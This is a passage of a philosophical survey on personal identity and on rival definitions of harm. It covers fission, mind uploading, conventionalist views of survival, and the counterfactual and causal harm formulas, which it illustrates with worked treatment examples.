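Noonan thinks the fission argument fails even without the permissive view. A man becomes a widower when his long-separated wife dies, but her death doesn't change him in himself, and no one stops existing through a change of that kind. Suppose a patient survives with the left half of his brain when surgeons destroy the right half. If they put the right half into another body instead, nothing changes on the left. So whoever wakes up with the left half after a double transplant must also have existed before the operation. Parfit could resist this by making a person's survival depend on whether a rival exists, as his own criterion does. Noonan replies that this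 makes people more like holes, which can disappear because someone lowers the ground around them.

David Lewis had earlier proposed that the two people overlap before they divide. Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, answered that one person's survival could then lie in somebody else's future. Suppose one of the two dies the day after the operation. On Lewis's account, that person already existed before the operation, but the two shared every thought then, so neither could have worried about himself in particular.

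Given Noonan's objection, I would not treat the fission argument as a proof. But division isn't as bad as death on his account either, because the person who wakes up in each bed existed before the operation. Neither side has to settle how many patients there were to decide whether the operation is worth having.

The number of patients comes up again in Merricks (2001), *Realism About Personal Identity Over Time*. Merricks denies that human convention ever settles whether a person survives, and criticises Parfit for treating some cases as questions about words. Merricks concludes that "Persons are not remotely like commonwealths", because a fully developed, conscious human organism is enough for one of us to exist, whatever conventions anyone has. A nation, by contrast, exists partly through its conventions, so convention may well decide whether today's Germany is the Germany of 1948.

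Parfit could answer that a ruling on cases in the middle of the spectrum only settles how far the word "me" extends, and doesn't create or destroy anyone. Merricks replies to views of this kind that if "me" could refer either to something that will survive the operation or to something that won't, both must already exist, and each will last or fail to last whatever we say. His argument shows that anyone who calls these questions verbal has to accept several candidates for "me", where Merricks thinks there is only one. But the argument is compatible with different accounts of what survival requires, so it doesn't settle whether a patient survives the replacement of half her cells.

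### Animals and further facts

Animalists think that each of us is a human animal. On this view, the scanned patients seem to have died, because the machine destroyed the animals. Parfit tests a related view, that a person survives only if the same body continues, by imagining a paralysed man whose identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft the man's head onto his brother's healthy body. If identity follows the body, the man would die and his brother would wake up with the man's memories. Parfit thinks the man should still accept the operation, because it amounts to a very large transplant and would cure his paralysis.

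An animalist can avoid this result by saying that a human animal goes where its brain goes, because the brain is such an important part of it. According to Suikkanen's *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, Parfit himself briefly adopted animalism in the 1990s. In *Persons, bodies, and human beings* (2008), Parfit again distinguished a person from the animal, much as a statue is distinct from its bronze, and held that psychological continuity is what matters morally. Even if animalists are right about what we are, they still have to argue that the animal's survival is what we should care about.

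Other philosophers believe that survival is a further fact, beyond any facts about bodies and mental links. A soul that stays with one body or moves to another would supply such a fact. Parfit thinks this could have been true but sees no good evidence for it. *The Further Fact View of Personal Identity* defends the view by describing division from the patient's side. If I were the patient, it seems I could wake up as one of the two resulting people, as the other, or not at all, and that these would be different outcomes. Parfit regards them as three descriptions of one outcome, and asks what could make them different.

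Defenders of the further fact can reply that this fact doesn't consist in anything else. I don't see how either side could refute the other with another imagined case. But if the fact exists, no scan or interview would reveal it, so a reporter could mention it only as a possibility that nobody knows how to check.

### Three ways to upload Dave

Uploading moves a mind from a brain to a computer. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that it raises no harder problem about identity than moving someone into a new body. There is also the question whether a computer can support a mind at all. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, discusses both questions, and compares three procedures for a patient called Dave:

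- **Destructive uploading:** technicians scan and destroy the brain, as in Plan B, perhaps by freezing it and recording it layer by layer.
- **Gradual uploading:** tiny devices learn to do the work of individual neurons and replace them one by one.
- **Non-destructive uploading:** a scanner records the brain in enough detail to simulate it and leaves it unharmed.

Chalmers supposes that each new part of Dave's brain does exactly what the old one did. As the replacement goes on, Dave's conscious experience could vanish suddenly, fade, or stay as it was. A sudden loss is hard to believe, because replacing a single neuron would have to switch his experience off. If it faded, Dave might see in black and white while sincerely describing bright colours. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that the experience would stay. People who think that consciousness requires living tissue can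 reply that Dave might simply be wrong about his own experience. That would be strange, but nobody can rule it out by measuring consciousness directly.

If the upload is conscious, we can still ask whether it is Dave. Chalmers gives an argument for each answer. The pessimistic argument starts from non-destructive uploading, which leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends, because BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the old brain is still working, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave.

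The optimistic argument starts from gradual uploading. Suppose Dave has 1 per cent of his brain replaced each month. He seems to survive the first month, and every later month changes just as little, so he seems to survive all hundred months. Chalmers then speeds up the process from months to hours, minutes and seconds. If Dave survives when the process takes a few seconds, it is hard to see why he should die when it happens all at once.

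The conclusions conflict, so at least one argument must fail. An optimist can say that only the closest successor counts as Dave, and that DigiDave qualifies once BioDave is gone. But Noonan complained that this makes one person's survival depend on what happens to another. Chalmers thinks the optimist does better to treat non-destructive uploading as a division, in which Dave survives in Parfit's sense as both BioDave and DigiDave. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages of a gradual replacement help preserve identity, so skipping them could be fatal.

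Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before destructive uploading. He calls gradual uploading the safest method and is reasonably confident that people would survive it. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reject this preference. The Argument from Below supports them, because on that argument the order of removing and inserting doesn't matter. Still, a patient who is unsure about that argument loses nothing by choosing the gradual method if both are available.

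Philosophers were divided about the closest case to uploading when PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed 931 of them in 2009. It asked whether teletransportation with new matter is survival or death. The figures, as Chalmers gives them, count everyone who accepted an answer or leaned towards it:

| View of personal identity | Share of all respondents | Of these, survival | Of these, death |
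|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

Overall, 38 per cent chose survival and 31 per cent chose death. More than a fifth of those who held a psychological view still called teletransportation death, so you can't tell somebody's verdict from their general theory. Some of them may think survival requires memories to last in the normal way, through a living brain.

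### How much each part of survival should count

People who disagree about whether the upload is Dave could agree on what each procedure preserves, assuming that the simulation is accurate:

| | Destructive | Gradual | Non-destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave's living brain | No | No, by the end | Yes, in BioDave |
| Memory and character | Yes | Yes | Yes, in both at first |
| Activity without a break | No | Yes | Yes, in BioDave |
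| Only one successor | Yes, if technicians run one copy | Yes | No |

If Parfit is right, once we have this table and an answer about consciousness, the only question left is how much each row should count. Parfit gives the body very little weight. But a patient could accept the whole fission argument and still care greatly about keeping her own brain. Parfit cites the philosopher Peter Unger, who held that what matters is the survival of enough of the brain to support basic mental functions. Unger would have reason to choose survival with a damaged brain over a perfect copy.

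A person can also lose their memories but keep their character, or the reverse. Parfit would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him "a quite different and obnoxious character". A woman who treasures her memories of her children might choose the surgery. A scanner that could save only memory or only character would therefore need different settings for different patients.

Since connectedness comes in degrees, somebody also has to decide how much change is too much for a person to survive. Parfit imagines two people who fuse into one. One hates red hair and always votes Labour, the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative, and the new person is a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair. He thinks fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly death, and adds that only very self-satisfied people would regard such changes to themselves as death.

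Uniqueness may matter for reasons that have little to do with survival. Two Daves can't both be sole owner of the house, and Dave's wife may not want two husbands. In Parfit's example about punishment, the traveller commits a crime before a replica called Backup exists. Backup remembers the crime as if he had done it, and a judge gives him a life sentence. Most of us would agree with Backup that he can't deserve punishment for something that happened before he existed. Anyone who agrees but also claims that the traveller survives as Backup has to explain why guilt doesn't carry over too.

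Parfit's comparison between copying and ordinary survival can also support two different conclusions. If copying is about as good as ordinary survival, we could conclude that a copied patient has lost almost nothing. Or, as Parfit also says, we could conclude that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated, and care less about our own futures.

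## Letting people's own view of themselves decide whether they survive

A patient may accept everything Parfit tells her about brains and memories and still care about something he thinks she should give up. Some philosophers think what she cares about helps settle whether she survives. Merricks rejects this idea but quotes an early statement of it by Robert Nozick. In 1981, Nozick wrote that people's identity through time is "partially determined by their own conception of themselves", and added that this conception may vary from person to person.

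Philosophers call views on which attitudes or practices partly determine whether a person survives an event "conventionalism about personal identity". Some prefer the name "conativism", from an old word for states such as desire, hope and dread.

Suppose Ruth and Tom enter the same copying machine, which works like Parfit's teletransporter. Ruth thinks of it as a fast way to travel and has made plans for the evening. Tom thinks it will kill him and has said goodbye to his family. They agree about every step of the procedure, and neither believes in souls.

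### One life to lead

Christine Korsgaard's account of the self begins with action. She reverses the usual view that we lead one continuing life because we are one person. Register, in *Does cognitive psychology imply pluralism about the self?*, quotes her 1989 statement, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." A woman with a dozen conflicting desires can follow only one course of action, and a plan that takes years needs someone who will still be there to carry it out. Ruth's copy will keep her appointments and finish her work, so it seems natural on this approach to say that Ruth survives. Tom's case is harder to judge because his copy could finish everything he began, but Tom made no plans beyond the machine.

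Marya Schechtman proposed in 1996 that people constitute themselves by understanding their lives as continuing stories. Ruth's story continues, while Tom tells his as ending. But infants and people with severe dementia can't tell such a story, and in 2014 Schechtman gave other people a much larger role in her account. On her later view, a person is whatever lives a "person life", which biological, psychological and social processes normally hold together.

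Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, in *Conativism about Personal Identity*, object to Schechtman's later view with the case of a man who regards the permanent loss of his mind as death and wants his organs donated if it happens. After an accident leaves him in a vegetative state, his family keep his body alive, visit him and read to him. On Schechtman's view he has survived. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller find it unpalatable that this depends so little on what he thought and cared about. Schechtman can point out that the family treat the man they visit as one person, not as several overlapping persons, one legal, one moral and one a member of the family.

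By this standard, Ruth and Tom get the same answer if their families, employers and courts take both copies back into their old places. Schechtman denies that this makes survival a matter of choice. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller still class her with the conventionalists, because different practices would have led to different answers.

### Practices that make a person

*How to be a Conventional Person* (2004), an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, defends a more radical view. It concerns "person-directed practices", such as looking forward to certain experiences as one's own, accepting blame for past actions and passing on property. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept the comparison with nations that Merricks rejects. If everybody stopped observing a country's borders and laws, the land and the people would remain but the nation would be gone. They think a conscious human being with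 no concern for any future would likewise be a human organism but not a person.

It follows that practices settle whether somebody is a person now, as well as whether she will survive tomorrow. Merricks thought this absurd, and asked who "honestly fears death by paradigm shift". Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reply that a law declaring brown-haired people not to be persons would not end anyone's existence, because they would go on making plans and hoping. They would stop being persons only if they lost all such attitudes, which would take a very long time if it could happen at all. We rarely notice the practices that make us persons, because almost everyone shares them until something like copying separates body from psychology.

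In the later paper, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller let each individual's basic feelings, such as anticipating an experience from the inside, decide whether that person survives. On this view, the machine will kill Tom partly because he dreads it, though most people would put the explanation the other way round. Ruth looks forward to the copy's evening as her own, so she survives. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller count it as an advantage that neither Tom nor Ruth has to be mistaken, since it is hard to find any fact that one of them has missed. They also think survival comes in degrees, because people care less about a distant future self with dementia or entirely different values.

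### Choosing what "I" refers to

In *Diachronic Self-making*, Kovacs gives attitudes a smaller role. He assumes the permissive view that Olson found in Parfit's argument, on which every stretch of matter through time makes up an object. At least two objects are then sitting in Tom's chair before the scan, one that will end in the machine and another that will continue as the copy. Tom's attitudes settle only which of them he refers to when he says "I". They don't create either object or change how long it lasts.

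According to Kovacs, "I" refers to the candidate that makes true as many of the speaker's beliefs about himself as possible. Tom believes he won't leave the machine, so his "I" refers to the thing that ends there, while Ruth's refers to something that goes on. "Now" works similarly. On a rainy day, "It's raining now" can be true during a two-second gap in the rain, because the speaker means the whole day.

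Kovacs also uses this idea to solve a puzzle created by his view that many more objects exist than we usually think. If so, something that began on your twentieth birthday and has all your apparent memories is also sitting in your chair. How do you know that you aren't that thing, and that you were ever a child? Kovacs answers that you believe you were a child, so your "I" refers to something that was one.

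Whether someone survives can depend on whether their beliefs or their feelings decide it. Kovacs imagines a man of nearly 140 who is about to divide into two. One of the resulting people will have organ transplants and live for decades. The other will soon be permanently unconscious, and doctors will study him to learn why some people live so long. The old man has long planned to give himself to this research, so Kovacs concludes that he continues as the unconscious one. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller could hardly agree, because they think that nobody who knows the facts can anticipate being something that has no experiences.

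Olson (2024), in *There Is No Such Thing as Conventionalism about Personal Identity*, argues that some claims under this name are intelligible but not really conventionalist, some are conventionalist but unintelligible, and others are both intelligible and conventionalist but not very interesting. Kovacs's view seems open to the complaint that it isn't really conventionalist, since on his account how long each object lasts is an ordinary fact. Kovacs can reply that Tom was asking about himself, and that Tom's beliefs help to settle which object Tom is.

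### Longenecker's case for the community

Kovacs thinks each individual has final authority over what their own "I" refers to. Suppose you have been talking to a visitor from space and learn that its body is a shell controlled by an insect-sized alien inside. You ought to start using "you" for the alien, but the alien needn't start using "I" for the shell. Longenecker, in *Community-Made Selves*, answers that we change our usage because we have learned which part controls the other, not because we defer to the alien's opinion of itself.

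In Longenecker's own example, Orin grows up among people who regard teletransportation as death. At thirty he moves to a place where everyone treats it as travel. Somebody finds him unconscious and sends him to hospital by teletransporter. The man who wakes up there concludes that Orin has died, takes the name Jurgen, and tells people that he is less than a year old and has never been to school. His friend Seika eventually explains that when she says "you" to him, she means somebody who survives teletransportation. Longenecker thinks this gives Jurgen a reason to change how he uses "I", though he may also try to change her mind. They have to negotiate, like a Briton and an American who find that only one of them counts a muffin as "tea".

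Now suppose Seika moves to Orin's old community and rents a flat for a year. She knows people there take a name on a contract to refer to someone who doesn't survive teletransportation. She privately means her name to refer to someone who does, but says nothing. Three months later she teletransports, and the landlord gives the flat to another tenant. If Seika's own attitudes fixed what "Seika" meant on the contract, the woman who came out of the machine could insist on staying. Longenecker thinks she clearly can't, just as a Canadian tenant can't pay in Canadian dollars when she knew the landlord meant American ones. If tenant and landlord had each been reasonably unaware of what the other meant, he thinks there would be no definite answer about what the contract meant.

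This is convincing about contracts. But a person can lose a flat without dying, and Tom isn't negotiating with anyone when he sits in the machine and dreads what comes next. Longenecker allows that a person's own attitudes can fix what "I" means when she is talking to herself. He also considers whether Tom's view should prevail because Tom's well-being is at stake, and replies that other people's is too. A mother who believes that the machine kills will grieve for a son who uses it. Her grief is a good reason for him to consider her feelings, but a weaker reason to think that she can make his journey fatal.

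### One answer for each judge, or no answer

*Conventionalist Accounts of Personal Identity Over Time*, a survey of these theories, also separates realizer-relative views from assessor-relative ones. On a realizer-relative view, Tom's attitudes may make the machine fatal to him, but if they do, it is true for everybody that he dies. On an assessor-relative view, which Kristie Miller has developed, the answer depends on the attitudes of whoever is judging, so Ruth can truly judge that both of them will survive while Tom truly judges that both will die.

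This makes good sense of how people behave. Tom may know how Ruth feels about the machine and still beg her not to get in. But if Ruth is unconscious and Tom has to decide for her, he needs to know whose attitudes to use. Miller suggests he could use Ruth's, much as we choose somebody's lunch by their taste rather than our own, though she allows other answers.

Miller (2024), in *Personal-identity non-cognitivism*, goes further and proposes that sentences about survival don't state facts. When Ruth says "I will survive", she expresses an attitude in which she claims certain future experiences as her own and cares about them as people care about their own futures. If she tells Tom "You will survive", she expresses a matching attitude towards him and may be recommending that he adopt hers. Miller thinks people go on arguing after they agree on the facts because they want their attitudes to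 match, since friendships and legal systems work badly when attitudes differ.

The account has trouble with sentences that express no such attitude. An insurance clerk may say "If Tom survives, we owe his family nothing" without caring about Tom or expecting anything of the machine. Philosophers who think moral sentences express attitudes face the same difficulty, and Miller assumes their replies will work here too.

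| View | Ruth, who expects to survive | Tom, who expects to die |
|---|---|---|
| Schechtman's person life | Survives if others give the copy her place | Survives if others give the copy his place |
| Braddon-Mitchell and Miller | Survives | Dies |
| Kovacs | Her "I" refers to something that continues | His "I" refers to something that ends |
| Longenecker, when they talk to others | Depends on what the speakers know and agree | Depends on what the speakers know and agree |
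| Assessor-relative view | Survives by Ruth's standard, dies by Tom's | Survives by Ruth's standard, dies by Tom's |
| Miller's non-cognitivism | Expresses an attitude, with no fact to report | Expresses the lack of that attitude, with no fact to report |

### Surviving by wishing

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller argue that even if attitudes settle survival, Tom couldn't save himself by changing his mind at the door, because people can't choose what to dread or desire. They also hold that some attitudes don't count, and imagine someone called Freddie who looks forward to being a dustbin. A dustbin has no experiences, so nobody who understood dustbins and thought clearly could anticipate being one. Kovacs also rules out candidates for "I" that contain too large a gap in space, time or psychology.

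Kovacs discusses a criminal who comes to believe sincerely that he never committed his crime. If he still hides from the police and feels he owes something to the victims, his other beliefs fit someone who did it, and he is deceiving himself. If he walks into a police station to report the crime as a witness, he may be a different person from the one who committed it. Kovacs responds to the worry that this makes guilt easy to escape. He thinks such complete disowning would be very rare, and he accepts that his view may force us to separate responsibility from identity.

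None of these limits helps to decide between Ruth and Tom, because both attitudes satisfy them. Suppose the copies in Plan B are conscious, and 600 of the thousand patients expect to survive as copies while 400 expect to die. If each patient's attitude decides whether they survive, scanning everyone causes 400 deaths. Scanning only the 600 and treating the other 400, of whom one in twenty will die, leads to 20. Oddly, a planner told to minimise deaths could do even better by persuading the 400 that they would survive as copies and then scanning everyone.

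Kovacs would exclude some ways of doing this. A belief doesn't count if it rests on misleading evidence, such as implanted false memories, and he sets aside brainwashing too. But he doesn't count philosophical reasoning as misleading evidence, so a patient converted by a clever argument would survive. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller describe a student who is ready to teletransport whenever the most eloquent lecturer favours psychological continuity, and who changes her mind when another lecturer argues for the body. They don't object to this, since desires have all sorts of causes. Such influence is more worrying when it comes from a planner with a target to meet. Developers who let patients' attitudes decide would need a separate rule against influencing those attitudes, perhaps enforced by recording each patient's view before the planner starts work.

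### When the copy disagrees

Tom's copy may wake up relieved and think "I made it". Kovacs holds that Tom was right to say he wouldn't survive, and that the copy is right too. Tom's "I" referred to the thing that ended in the machine, while the copy's "I" refers to a longer-lasting thing that was also in the chair beforehand. The copy's only mistake is to think that he was wrong yesterday about his own future, when yesterday's thought was about somebody else.

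A drawback of this view is that more than one person may have been sitting in Tom's chair. Kovacs accepts this, and admits that Olson has raised a serious problem about such short-lived thinkers. If you spend a month on a dull task to get a better job, there may be a thinker who exists only for that month and never gets the job. Kovacs leaves this problem for another occasion.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller allow survival to hold in only one direction. If Ruth's copy comes to share Tom's opinion of the machine, Ruth has survived as the copy by her own standard, but by the copy's standard it was never Ruth. This relation can't be identity, which always holds both ways, and they accept that. A registrar deciding whether the copy owns Ruth's house would still have to choose between Ruth's attitude before the scan and the copy's attitude after it.

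### Whose attitudes came first

Merricks also objects that conventionalism is circular, because conventions can't create people if people create conventions. *How to be a Conventional Person* answers that simpler creatures had simpler versions of the practices. Squirrels store nuts, and apes seem to have some regard for their own futures. Such habits could have developed gradually into person-directed practices as the creatures themselves developed, so people didn't have to exist before the practices began.

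Longenecker, in *Conventionalism about Persons and Reflexive Reference*, thinks the objection can be made stronger. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp in a world with no living minds and, by chance, produces an exact physical duplicate of an ordinary man. The duplicate could apparently think at once, although no attitudes existed before him. This is a problem for anyone who holds that attitudes must come before the thinker. But Braddon-Mitchell and Miller say that some of the practices are built into the being itself, and an exact duplicate would have ordinary hopes and fears from his first moment. Kovacs avoids the problem more simply, because on his view the objects exist whatever anybody thinks.

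### "But would it really be me?"

In another of Longenecker's cases, a traveller called Priya asks a teletransportation attendant, "Will I survive?" She is worried about a malfunction, and the machine's excellent record reassures her. Half an hour later she asks again, now accepting that the machine will work but wanting to know whether the person who comes out would really be her. The attendant tells her that her family and community will all treat her as the same person, and she asks the same question a third time.

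Longenecker thinks attitudes settle what "I" refers to in her first question but not in the second, where it refers to whatever is doing the thinking. How long that thing lasts doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. If it is only a momentary stage of a person, it won't survive the next minute whether or not Priya uses the machine. If many overlapping things are thinking at once, Priya can't tell which of them she is. One would end in the machine, one would continue either way, and one would continue only if she used it. Longenecker concludes that the reasons cancel out and Priya may as well go. Merricks, who thinks there is only one candidate in the chair, would have no reason to accept this calculation.

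Braddon-Mitchell and Miller consider a similar question from Freddie, who knows which future people she cares about and wonders whether she is right to. If her attitudes settle the matter, she seems to have nothing to wonder about. They concede that many people may use "same person" to mean whatever relation ought to guide their concern. Since they think nothing in the world determines which relation that is, they suggest that Freddie revise her concept and let her actual concerns decide. For people like Freddie, then, conventionalism is a proposal to change what they mean by survival.

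### People who disagree with themselves

A theory that relies on people's attitudes also needs those attitudes to be reasonably consistent. In 1970, the philosopher Bernard Williams described one operation in two ways that draw conflicting answers. When told that surgeons will swap their psychology with another person's, most people say they would wake up in the other body. When told that surgeons will replace their psychology with a new one and then torture their current body, most people expect to feel the pain.

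Register recounts experiments that found the same conflict. In 2005, Blok and colleagues asked people whether a man called Jim was still Jim after a brain transplant. On a scale from 0 to 9, their average agreement was 6.6 if his memories were preserved and 2.0 if they weren't. Nichols and Bruno later described a man who loses his whole psychology, and 72 per cent agreed that he would feel pain afterwards. But when they asked directly, more than 80 per cent rejected the claim that a future person could be you without any of your memories.

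Pluralists respond that "same person" covers several relations, perhaps one for responsibility and another for expecting pain. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept a version of this, in which a person's own concerns settle whether they survive in one sense and other people's practices settle whether they survive in another. The man in the vegetative state may then have died in the first sense and survived in the second, but his family still have to decide what to do with the ventilator.

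Register thinks the experiments don't support such a clean division. After Berniūnas and Dranseika explained to people the difference between being the same individual and merely being similar, memory loss no longer made a significant difference to their answers. Register suggests that each of us has one untidy idea of ourselves, and that different questions bring out different parts of it. What a person can survive then depends on what she would conclude if she made all her beliefs about herself fit together. For example, someone may insist on keeping her body only because she thinks her point of view would end without it. If she learned that her point of view could continue without her body, she would be willing to give up her body.

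Tom might be like this. If he dreads the machine only because he expects everything to go dark, and the copy will in fact see and feel, then on Register's account Tom may survive a journey he was sure would kill him. A reporter could reach that verdict only by predicting what Tom would have concluded from reasoning he never did. Williams's two descriptions suggest that the prediction could depend on which description Tom heard first.

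## Harm: rival definitions and the decisions they change

Most decisions about people leave no doubt about who survives, but a doctor choosing a drug still needs to know whom it would harm. Philosophers have found "harm" about as hard to define as "survival". This has become a practical problem because researchers now write formulas for machines to calculate harm. Under one formula but not another, a treatment that prevents thirty deaths in every hundred patients is more harmful than no treatment.

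### Worse off than what?

The counterfactual comparative account is the most popular definition of harm, according to *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025). On this account, an event harms someone overall if it makes things go worse for them than they would otherwise have gone (Hanna, *Harm*, 2015). A thief who takes your bicycle harms you because you would otherwise still have it.

One difficulty is pre-emption, where something else would have done the same damage anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him, so the heart attack didn't leave him worse off, but it seems absurd to deny that it harmed him.

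The account also has trouble distinguishing harming someone from failing to benefit them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him, though most people would say he merely wasn't generous.

On the temporal account, people suffer harm if they are worse off than they were before. Robin is no worse off than before, so the account gives the right answer about the clubs. *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2024) gives a counterexample in which Celia takes a medication before she becomes pregnant, and her son Dylan is born with a painful condition. Dylan didn't exist before, so he was never better off, and the temporal account implies that he wasn't harmed.

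The non-comparative account defines harm as being in a bad state, such as pain or disease. This covers Dylan but misses people who lose something and are still doing well. If you win the lottery and somebody steals half the money, the theft harms you even though having half a jackpot isn't a bad state.

Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines the temporal and non-comparative accounts, so that harm is either a loss of well-being or the presence of ill-being. This covers both Dylan and the lottery winner. It seems to miss the harm to a student whose postman destroys an unopened letter offering her a scholarship. She has lost no well-being and isn't in a bad state, but her life will go worse than it would have.

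All these definitions have trouble with acts that create people. Suppose a couple know that a child they conceive this month will have a painful illness but a life worth living, and that a child they conceive next year would be healthy. If they don't wait, the child can't complain that she would otherwise have been better off, because she would not have existed, and she wasn't better off earlier either. The non-comparative account can count her pain as a harm, but every life contains some pain, so it would count nearly every birth as harmful. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Gardner (2014) points out that a solution has to explain why the child's well-being seems to give some reason against what the couple did, but doesn't have to show that they acted wrongly overall.

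### Bradley's proposal to drop the word

In 2012, Bradley argued that the concept of harm was "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. His requirements for a definition, which Rabenberg lists in *Harm*, include that it fit the clear cases, apply to different sorts of beings, and not assume that harming is wrong. Bradley thought the counterfactual account was the most promising, but that pre-emption and failures to benefit were fatal to it.

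Some philosophers have replied with new definitions. *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, for instance, proposes that harming someone means having a negative influence on their well-being. But to apply this definition to the case of the approaching cannonball, we still have to decide what counts as an influence.

People can use "harm" without trouble once they name the comparison. Alastair Norcross has long argued that whether an act harms someone depends on which alternative the speaker has in mind. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Ben Eggleston objects that Norcross could then truthfully say yesterday that an act harmed someone and truthfully deny it today. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, accepts that some implications of his view are strange but not that they are too strange to believe. Much of the strangeness disappears if speakers state the alternative, because a claim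 like "This drug left her worse off than no drug would have" doesn't become false when people start considering a different alternative.

Dropping the word "harm" would also leave the main difficulty in place, because someone who asks whether a drug "lowers well-being" must still decide what to compare it with. And other people will keep using the word. The European Commission's proposal for the EU's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, doctors promise to do no harm, and Jerome Wakefield defines a mental disorder as a "harmful dysfunction".

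### Counting the patients who would have lived

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula. It compares what happened to a person with what would have happened under a "default action", such as giving no treatment:

> harm(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here *a* is the action taken, *x* is the situation beforehand, and *y* is the outcome. The default action is *ā*, and *y′* is an outcome it might have produced. *P* is the probability that the default action would have produced *y′*, given everything that actually happened, and *U* measures how good an outcome is for the person. The "max" counts only losses, so a possible gain can't cancel a possible loss. The formula adds up these losses over every *y′*.

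Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of those who take it and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Of 100 patients who take Treatment 1, 60 are cured and half of the other 40 recover on their own, so 80 live, the same number as with Treatment 2.

Everyone who dies after Treatment 1 would have died without it, so its harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated. If recovery scores 1 and death 0, its expected harm is 0.1 per patient. Richens and colleagues think this explains why doctors prefer Treatment 1 even though the recovery rates are the same.

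The figure of 0.1 relies on the assumption that the allergy is unrelated to a patient's ability to recover naturally. If all the allergic patients would have died without the drug, the harm would be zero, and if all of them would have recovered, it would be 0.2. An ordinary trial can't distinguish these cases by comparing recovery rates, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it. So even the factual part of a harm calculation may require knowing how the disease and the drug work.

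Richens and colleagues account for harm in a decision by multiplying it by a number, λ (lambda), and subtracting the result from the expected value of the outcome. An agent with λ set to zero treats causing a death the same as failing to prevent one. They tried this on a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The best dose was 19.3 milligrams a day with λ at zero and 17.3 with λ at 100. A somewhat lower dose could reduce harm by 90 per cent while reducing the drug's effect by only 2 per cent.

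Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding risk. In one example, an AI assistant manages an uncertain investment for Alice. It can enlarge or shrink the investment, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises uncertainty never makes the trade, because the existing uncertainty would remain, but one that gives enough weight to avoiding harm does, because Alice can only gain from it. Richens and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, any system that scores only actions and outcomes will choose needlessly harmful actions in some changed environment, even after retraining.

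### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Beckers and colleagues put causation at the centre of their definition. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of well-being.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

We test for causation by imagining the alternative while holding some of the actual facts fixed. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, since he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default level is life without them. But if Batman were a professional golfer who had bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, at the start of every season, the default could include the clubs, in which case keeping them for himself would harm Robin.

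In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) apply this approach to the two treatments. They take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every other option, including the other treatment. Of the 20 patients in a hundred who die after Treatment 1, 16 would have lived on Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms them. Treatment 2 itself causes all 20 of its deaths. By the same reasoning, leaving a hundred patients untreated harms 46 of the 50 who die, because at least one of the treatments would have saved them.

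| Per hundred patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmed, compared with no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Harmed, by the causal definition (Beckers and colleagues) | 46 | 16 | 20 |

If Treatment 1 ran out, a hospital that aimed only to minimise harm would withhold Treatment 2 under the formula of Richens and colleagues but give it under the causal definition. Beckers and colleagues object that a hospital could avoid all harm under that formula by treating nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison. We can judge whether a doctor neglected her patients by comparing what she did with the treatment she should have given. They also object that the causal definition makes Treatment 1 harmful, although it leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would. Doctors would normally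 call such a drug less effective, not harmful. Both objections are fair, because a patient deciding whether to take a drug and a family suing a hospital need different comparisons.

The two definitions disagree more sharply about a case that Richens and colleagues invented. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

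Under the counterfactual formula, the officer did no harm, because the soldier would have died either way. The causal definition lets us hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. With that fixed, if the officer had attempted a rescue, the second sharpshooter wouldn't have fired either and the soldier would have lived, so the officer's decision counts as harming him. This seems wrong, since no rescue could have succeeded. But the causal definition also relied on holding facts fixed to get the right answer about Batman.

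Richens and colleagues handle such cases by letting the user choose which effects of an action to count. In the Batman example, the user can ignore that the heart attack prevented the cannonball from killing him. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the user too much freedom to get the answer they want.

### Comparing treatments in pairs

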